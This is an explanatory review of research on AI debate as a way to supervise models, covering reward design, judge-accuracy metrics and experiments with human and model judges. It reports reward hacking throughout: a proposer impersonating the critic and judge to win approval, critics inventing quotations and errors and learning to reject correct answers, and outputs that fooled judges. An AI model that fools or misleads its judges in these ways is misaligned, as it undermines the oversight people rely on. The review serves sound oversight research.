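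In preliminary runs, the judge favoured long critiques, so critiques grew much longer and won on almost all prompts. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limit didn't apply to the critic's private reasoning or to the proposer's solution. To keep training stable, the researchers also cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of the value used when training the proposer alone.

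In a longer version, the proposer writes a rebuttal before the judge votes. The rebuttal also has a word limit and receives the same reward as the solution.

### Measuring the judge during training

A rising reward can mean that the solutions are improving or that the judge has become easier to fool. To distinguish the two, Kenton and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with the answer key and calculate the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

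MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and a negative value means the judge favours wrong answers.

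Take 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, and two invented judges:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Strict | 40 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 68% | 0.47 |

The lenient judge is right more often, largely because most solutions are correct, but the strict judge is better at separating correct solutions from wrong ones and has a higher MCC. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as a fall in MCC during training.

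### Training with and without a critic

When the judge scored a lone proposer, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. The peaks on the validation problems were:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, lone proposer | 72.6% |
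| Judge, proposer and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the lone proposer and the answer key. This share is uncertain because the researchers trained with the answer key only once. If that run had peaked one percentage point higher or lower, the share would be about 37% or 57%. The comparison between the two judged methods uses three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

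The difference after the peak matters more than the two points at the peak. Finding the best moment to stop requires an answer key, which developers wouldn't have on tasks where they need a judge. Comparing peaks therefore makes the lone proposer look better than it would in practice.

The transcripts explain much of its decline. In one problem, a boss delivers nine letters one at a time, each on top of a pile, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. It assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But if k of those seven letters are left, letter 9 can come in any of k + 1 places, or the secretary may have typed it already. Adding up these k + 2 possibilities for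 every choice of letters gives 704.

The proposer then added approving comments to its solution, written as if by the critic and the judge, including "Bob can't find flaws". This run had no critic. The judge repeated the argument and accepted 128. Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

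With a critic present, the proposer didn't develop these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic became less honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some critiques identified real gaps. In one minimisation problem, the critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the solution relied on a value that could never occur, and the judge confirmed this. Other critiques were about trivial ambiguities, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

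For competition problems, an answer key can reveal all this. For tasks without one, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. However, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before scoring did very well according to a stronger "gold-standard" judge by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also fooled the model judge of a popular benchmark. A high score from a better judge may therefore show only that the policy has learned tricks that work on both that judge and the one used in training.

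### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

A judge that can solve most of the problems itself may not need much help, so Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the proposer did worst alone, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, its accuracy nearly matched what it had reached under the standard judge with only a critique. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

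This improvement came from debates in which the critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and emphasised its accusations with bold type and capitals. The proposer's rebuttals were much the same. Even so, the rebuttal seemed to bring the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than that of a normally instructed proposer, but training raised it to a similar peak. Their explanation is that solving the problem is an easier way to convince the judge than defending a deliberate mistake. A proposer trained without a critic also stopped following its instructions, so the reward accounts for much of the recovery. The critic again kept the judge reliable for longer.

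With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept fabricating errors throughout training, and the judge did worse, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy. The paper calls such tests mild. A model can easily stop following an instruction in its prompt if doing so raises the reward, but a harmful goal acquired in earlier training may be harder to remove.

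### Why choosing between two solutions made things worse

Kenton and colleagues also tried training without a critic by showing the judge two solutions to the same problem. The preferred solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. They hoped a correct solution would help the judge see what was wrong with an incorrect one, but the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

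DPO trains on pairs of solutions in which one is labeled the winner, so a model judge that produces these labels must pick a winner even if both solutions are right or both are wrong. Suppose that 75% of solutions are correct and that each pair contains two independent attempts. Then 56% of pairs contain two correct answers and 6% contain two wrong ones. In these 62% of pairs, the correctness of the final answer can't decide the winner. Length or a confident tone may decide it instead, and the policy will learn to produce more of whatever does. The real share of such pairs is probably higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

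Judging each solution separately reduces this problem. If two correct solutions both receive all eight votes, they earn equal rewards, so the update doesn't favour either. Developers who need pairs could hold a debate about each solution, pair one that won most of its votes with one that lost most of them, and discard the rest. The labels would still contain the judge's mistakes, but fewer would come from forced choices.

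The pairwise test was preliminary and involved no critic, so it doesn't show how a judge would choose between two solutions after reading a critic's objections to both. It also used continuous reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more chances to discover what the judge rewards than a single round of DPO on a fixed set of pairs would.

### When the critic wins against correct answers

A smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, shows what can happen when the critic gains an advantage over the proposer. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, and the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. In the longer of the two debate formats, the critic criticized the solution, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last.

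The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy for both debate formats was between that of a lone proposer and that of training with an answer key, as the researchers had hoped. With a copy of Qwen as the judge, the methods' results were hard to distinguish, probably because this judge was already almost always right.

But in the longer format, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed at first that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same trend appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

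The critic had thus replaced over-endorsement with *over-rejection*, a tendency to reject correct answers. This happened because the critic's reward is higher whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. The incentive to mislead the judge grows as the proposer improves. If 90% of solutions are correct and the judge makes no mistakes, the critic's average reward is only 0.1, and finding real errors can't raise it because the judge already rejects every wrong solution. Persuading the judge to reject half of the correct solutions as well would raise it to 0.55.

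Several differences between the two experiments may explain why one judge stayed reliable and the other didn't:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement | Policy starts slightly below the judge's own 67% | Policy has already mastered much of the dataset |
| Private reasoning | No stated limit | At most 768 tokens (word fragments) |
| Length of a critique | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
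| Last word | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Runs per judged method | Three or four | One |

The Qwen critic had little space to look for errors but plenty to write its critique, while the Gemini critic could think at length but had to write briefly. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the other team shortened the reasoning because its policy would otherwise have had too little left to learn. If so, accuracy may have risen partly because the policy learned to finish its solutions in the available space.

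Since everything differs at once, this comparison can't establish that word limits made the difference. The preliminary Gemini runs are better evidence, because the same kind of critic overwhelmed the same judge when the critic had no word limit. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and if a word limit forces a critic to leave out the explanation, the judge may accept a wrong answer.

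One remedy would be to reward the critic for being right. Kenton and colleagues tested this on solutions from a frozen policy, using the answer key to set the critic's reward. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it directly for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them.

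### Why the proposer can still improve

The team behind the Qwen experiment suggests that the proposer has an incentive to give its best answer even when the judge will probably reject it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide a way to check this. They study GRPO with a judge that gives each response a reward of 0 or 1 and makes mistakes. In their analysis, the direction of learning depends on

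J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

The average advantage of a correct response is J/σ higher than that of a wrong one, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, training makes correct responses more probable. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, it makes wrong responses more probable.

Suppose 90% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 27.5% of the time, whereas accepting everything would be right 90% of the time. But J is 0.15, and the average advantage of correct solutions is still about 0.39 higher than that of wrong ones. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 3.33. The ratio of the two gaps is 0.12, which equals this judge's MCC, because the two formulas imply that, for yes-or-no rewards, MCC is the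 fraction of a perfect judge's signal that remains. The judge's errors therefore slow learning without changing its direction.

Rad and colleagues confirmed the turning point at J = 0 by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs while randomly corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The Qwen debate team's explanation is therefore sound, provided the judge still accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones, as the rise in the proposer's accuracy suggests.

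This condition may not last, because a model judge's errors aren't random. If the policy learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that the judge usually accepts, J falls, possibly below zero. The critic can also push J towards zero if its attacks work equally well on right and wrong solutions.

Even a positive J helps little if the judge rejects nearly everything, because the update depends on differences in reward within a group. In the example above, the judge accepts 18.5% of solutions, so if its verdicts are independent, it rejects all eight solutions in a group about 19% of the time. If it accepted only 2%, it would reject the whole group 85% of the time, and the proposer would learn nothing from most questions.

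A judge's average accuracy can also hide a kind of question on which it rejects most correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7–8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that one model already answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model refused on new questions to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously known.

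The model hadn't forgotten the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused. To establish the cause, they built a grader that accepted the same number of answers as the answer key and changed only its twelve verdicts on former capitals. The refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them. The loss didn't show up in the overall accuracy or abstention rate.

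In the two debate experiments, abstaining earned no reward, so the proposer couldn't use it to escape criticism. On open-ended tasks, a policy can often avoid criticism by hedging or choosing a safer subject. If a critic learns to discredit one kind of correct answer, the policy may learn to stop giving answers of that kind.

Habits of presentation also spread to new questions. When Yue and Vance used a grader that favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to unfamiliar questions in all eight runs. But wrong answers that a judge had accepted mostly stayed limited to the questions where the model had learned them. This fits the Gemini experiment, where rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to validation problems better than rewards from the answer key did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every problem, while mathematical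 skills are more specific. A policy may therefore need only a few exploitable questions to learn a trick it can use everywhere.

### Does the critic need training?

The critic may learn to mislead the judge, but Kenton and colleagues conclude that it still has to learn alongside the proposer. In their preliminary experiments, debates with a frozen critic did no better than a lone proposer, and neither did debates that could end in a draw. They don't report how far the results fell short.

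Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Most earlier tests without training had looked at the judge's verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved them for three of five pairs of models. Arcadia instead asked which solutions training would favour if it rewarded the judge's choices. It had the debater model write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and used the judge's estimate of how likely the solution was to be correct as the score.

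Choosing the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions imitates the pressure of training on the proposer. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, this *best-of-n* procedure selects it with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

The probability of drawing the top solution out of 50 rises from 2% with one draw to 18% with ten. Drawing several critiques and keeping the one that lowers the score most puts similar pressure on the critic. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and weaker open-weight models as judges, on 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

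Without a critic, stronger selection of programs raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct programs. An ordinary critique of each program prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference for programs, puzzles or proofs. A rebuttal round helped with programs and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs, where letting the proposer reason at greater length worked better.

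A follow-up analysis posted alongside the results separates two effects of having more critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques made the selection much more accurate, presumably because one unusually good or bad critique mattered less. Searching for the harshest critique added little, except on programs with a rebuttal round. Some of the apparent benefit of competition may therefore come from asking the judge more than once.

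One example also shows that a critique can succeed even when its calculation is wrong. A program was meant to calculate the expected number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree, starting from the centre. The critic tested it on a centre with two neighbours, where the program's formula gave 6, and claimed that the correct value was 4. The judge's estimated probability that the program was correct fell to zero, compared with 59% after a weaker critique that had also arrived at 6. Arcadia counts the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The true value is 5, since the first move reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The program was wrong, but the judge had accepted an incorrect calculation as proof.

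The disagreement over frozen critics may come from the difference between selection and training. Best-of-n selects only from what the original model already writes, and treats each question separately. Training can make a rare trick common and apply it to every question, as happened when the lone Gemini proposer learned to impersonate the judge. A critic that adapts may become useful only once training has spread such a trick. Arcadia says that its selection pressure may have been too weak to reveal this benefit, and that random variation could have hidden a small one.

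### Prover-estimator debate in practice

The protocols with stronger guarantees have rarely been tested in training. Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate with small Llama models and questions about long texts in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium study. The prover (Alice) defended the claim that a given answer was correct, the estimator (Bob) gave probabilities for its sub-claims, and a larger model judged the final claim.

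Following the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the researchers updated the estimator more often than the prover, in every iteration rather than every fifth. They trained the estimator to minimise the *Brier score*, which is (y − p)², where p is the estimator's stated probability that a claim is true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so a useful estimator must score below that.

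Models with 1 billion parameters barely learned during training. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% although it could read the whole text. The prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, so the final judgment was a poor indicator of whether the original answer was correct.

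Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. By their measurements, the prover hardly changed from the starting model, so it never came close to playing as skillfully as the theorem assumes. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger model's labels instead of through its payoff in the game. The debates were short, and none of the tests involved deliberately obfuscated arguments.

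The results show that the incentives can have an effect only if the prover can divide a claim sensibly and the estimator gives probabilities that carry some information. Guan and Hou propose establishing these abilities separately, by selecting coherent sub-claims and training the estimator on them until its probabilities are reliable, before the two models train against each other. Computing time is another obstacle, as the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

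## How often judges reach the right verdict

A reward based on verdicts is useful only if the verdicts tend to be right. Most experiments on judges' accuracy involve no training. A judge answers questions after reading a debate, after hearing a single advocate, or with no help, and the researchers compare the verdicts with an answer key.

### Debates about hidden pixels

The 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one named the correct digit while the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was a small image classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels, and the debaters were search programs that explored thousands of possible continuations of the debate before each move.

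The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. After a debate that revealed six pixels, it sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images. This share fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. A single advocate who chose pixels carefully could also reveal more than random pixels do, but the experiment didn't test this, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

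A re-run in 2026 added consultancy, in which a single advocate argues without an opponent. The re-run divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. The advocate named whichever class it could most easily convince the judge of, and the main measure was how often that class was right. As the consultant's search improved, it found more sets of cells that made a wrong class look convincing to a judge trained only on random cells, and its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points on six versions of the image collections. When an opponent chose half of the cells, accuracy stayed roughly level.

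But averaging the judge's opinion over random sets of cells worked almost as well, and debate never beat it by more than 2.9 points. The opponent had kept the advocate from using misleading evidence but contributed little itself. Debate's advantage over consultancy also disappeared when the researchers trained a judge on the evidence each method produced and let it see the advocate's claim. On handwritten digits, consultancy then reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. However, this training requires correct labels, and debate is meant for tasks that have none.

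### Stories the judge cannot read

The first experiments with written arguments found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to answer a two-option question about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. Quotations that pointed to the relevant passages helped, raising accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3% on one large group of questions. Adding an argument for each answer lowered it to 71.7%.

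*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals, because the arguments in the team's earlier experiment did not respond to each other. Judges who saw only the story and quotations answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals answered 72.2% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. In both experiments, the judges could search the story themselves.

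Results improved once researchers hid the story from judges. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Judges saw only the short passages that debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters and often repeated itself. It was also less convincing when it defended a wrong answer in a consultancy. Judges still reached the right answer in 87% of those cases, compared with 60% when a person defended the wrong one.

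Three months later, stronger models produced a clear gain. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4 Turbo and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Guessing would give 50% in every row of this table:

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Question alone | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
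| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. The judge was less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. The debate result is encouraging for training, which also pushes models to become more persuasive.

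### Why hidden information matters

Hiding the text makes debate look good because the judge starts near 50%, with plenty of room to improve, and because the debaters can settle a dispute with a quotation that neither can fake. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way of noticing.

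In a mathematics problem, by contrast, the judge can already see everything but can't tell whether a step follows, and quotations can't give it that ability. This is closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant to address. Researchers can give a judge a story it hasn't read, but not the reasoning ability of a stronger model. In the same experiment, a model judge that read the full story scored 92.5%, well above the 76% it reached through debate.

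In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared both situations on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four models as judges. On the three sets with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. All four did better still when they could read the article.

On questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate again beat consultancy. The comparison with unaided answers was less favourable:

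| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The results for the two judges in the middle are the most informative, since these judges were weaker than the debaters but could follow their arguments. Debate helped them little or not at all. Consultancy with assigned answers was easy to beat, since a judge who ignored the consultant and answered alone would often have done better.

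Kenton and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that developers tune models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or made results worse. The researchers suggest that a weak judge asked to do this may rely on its own reasoning and disregard the debaters' better reasoning.

### People with balanced prior beliefs

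In most of these experiments, the judges started without an opinion. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, their initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. People who supervise AI systems will often already have a belief about the question. If that belief is usually right, the debate may have contributed little to a high final score.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* around this problem. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The experiments involved 507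 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from models.

The researchers arranged for about half the judges in each condition to hold a true general belief about the topic and half a false one. The general belief makes one of the specific statements more plausible. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, rather than the true statement that it restricted an existing market. By including both kinds of judge, the researchers can detect whether a debate corrects people who were mistaken and whether it misleads people who were right.

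Each person judged a single session and answered before and after it. Accuracy among people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Chance may explain this contrast. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and a group that starts low by chance tends to score higher when it answers again. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance, with about a hundred people in each condition. However, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in another group that read debates before holding a discussion. That gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but a low starting score can't explain it.

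Another group read a debate about one statement, then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic, and were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the group may have been guessing.

People were more often correct when they were confident after the debate. Across everyone who read a debate on the statement they had to judge, 61.3% of answers were correct, compared with 74.0% of answers given with at least 75% confidence. A developer could therefore discard low-confidence verdicts and train on the rest, but would lose many labels.

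### Judges with opposed views on COVID-19

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), tested judges on COVID-19, a subject people feel strongly about. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued using reference sources.

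Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The difference between the final scores is statistically significant, so this is stronger evidence that an opponent helps than the later experiment provides. However, each person judged several sessions, so the results are not fully independent.

Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about seven points. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views, but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Consultants who contradicted the judge changed the minds of three-quarters of the judges who had been wrong, but also of half of those who had been right. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

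The two groups had opposed views of the pandemic but were almost equally accurate at the start, at 64.2% and 62.0% in the debate condition. Being sceptical evidently didn't help people identify which specific claims were false. The experiment shows that debate helps people with different outlooks, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a belief that leads directly to the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues linked the general belief to the specific statement for this reason.

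### Models as judges

For training, the results with model judges matter most, since people can't judge every response. Carro and colleagues first asked models for their own opinion, then showed them the debate:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
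| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy, about as much as it fell with debate, so having an opposing debater gave this judge no clear protection. The small Gemma model went from being a useful judge to doing no better than chance.

Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data, so debate had little room to improve their verdicts and much more room to worsen them. The model judges in the hidden-story experiment, by contrast, couldn't have known the answer. Carro and colleagues also point to Elasky and colleagues, who found no benefit on code and logic tasks where the critic had no advantage over the judge.

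To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers then instructed the judge models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Initial accuracy dropped to about 50%, as intended. Debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but other judges hardly improved. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate strengthened whichever belief the judge had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those given the false one.

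These last figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may be following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate. The results without assigned beliefs don't have this problem, and they already show that a debate that helps one judge can harm another that started with similar accuracy.

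### Panels of judges

Several judges together might be more accurate than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues combined answers that people had given individually into group decisions. Under simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. They also weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, so that one person who was 90% confident would outvote two who were each 40% confident. This gave the best result of any method with human judges, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

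Discussing a debate after reading it did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. When one person discussed the debate with two models that argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers built panels of three or seven model judges in which those who held the true belief were either a majority or a minority by one. No way of combining the judges' answers significantly improved accuracy over the panel's accuracy before the debate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted voting changed accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%. Making the copies discuss the question until they agreed lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority switched to the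 wrong answer.

Discussion among the copies produced conformity. After reading the debate, a judge in the minority on a three-member panel changed its answer during the discussion 25% of the time, against 8% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. The pressure wasn't even, either:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
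|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong, even though they had started out more confident. This asymmetry is suggestive at best, because it was not significant in the three-judge panels after controlling for confidence (p = 0.22). It may also have arisen because the models held their assigned beliefs more firmly when those beliefs were false.

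Mixed panels reversed the pattern, clearly so with seven judges. In those panels, debate lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, and the discussion that followed raised it to 64.3%, an overall gain of only 3 percentage points. Unlike the uniform panels, the mixed ones used several models and gave each judge a different demographic persona, and either difference could be responsible for the reversal.

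### From verdicts to rewards

Judges' accuracy at answering time indicates whether a policy could learn anything useful from the reward at the start of training. As explained earlier, the direction of learning depends on J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. For a judge who must choose between one true and one false statement, J equals twice the accuracy minus one. The 88% that human judges reached with hidden stories corresponds to J = 0.76, and the 57.6% in the 2026 experiment to J = 0.15. The 47.5% with Gemma puts J at about zero, so the policy would learn nothing useful.

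This conversion fails when the policy chooses its own answers, because right and wrong answers are then no longer equally common. Kenton and colleagues examined that case using only sessions where the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have given anyway. On questions without hidden text, this answer was correct 84% of the time. Judges accepted a consultant's wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones. When a second debater argued against the answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

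Such a change can barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose that without an opponent, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones, and that with an opponent, it accepts 85% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. If 84% of answers are correct, the judge is right 78% of the time without the opponent and 79% with it. But J rises from 0.05 to 0.30, so by this measure the debate would give the policy a learning signal six times as large.

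It is harder to predict how verdicts will change once the debaters train against the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after debaters have converged in training, and that the models they tested had already been trained to be honest, which may handicap whichever debater has to lie. They found that stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, a weaker trend than Khan and colleagues had seen with hidden stories. The debaters in these experiments also argued without the restrictions on sub-claims that the later theorems require. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) studies this unrestricted format.

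Judges' accuracy before training is an incomplete guide to their accuracy afterward. In the Qwen experiment, the judge became much less accurate after 50 steps while the proposer kept improving. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* offers a cleaner comparison, between debate and *double consultancy*, in which two models argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. When each model gets only one turn, the two formats look the same to the judge, and before training judges were equally accurate with both. The training differed only in that one set of models learned to beat an opponent and the other learned to convince a judge without one. After training, judges were more accurate with the models that had trained as debaters.

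## Why a judge endorses a wrong answer

When Elasky and colleagues tested judges with five pairs of models and four formats, the most common fault was over-endorsement, or accepting wrong answers. It accounted for at least 70% of the judge's mistakes in 14 of the 20 combinations. The transcripts show how this happens and why a critic prevents it with some judges but not others.

### Five debaters and their judges

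In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution and a second copy of it critiqued that solution. The critic could agree or object, unlike the critics in the training experiments, which were rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The code tasks were 976 programming-competition problems with hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

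| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% |
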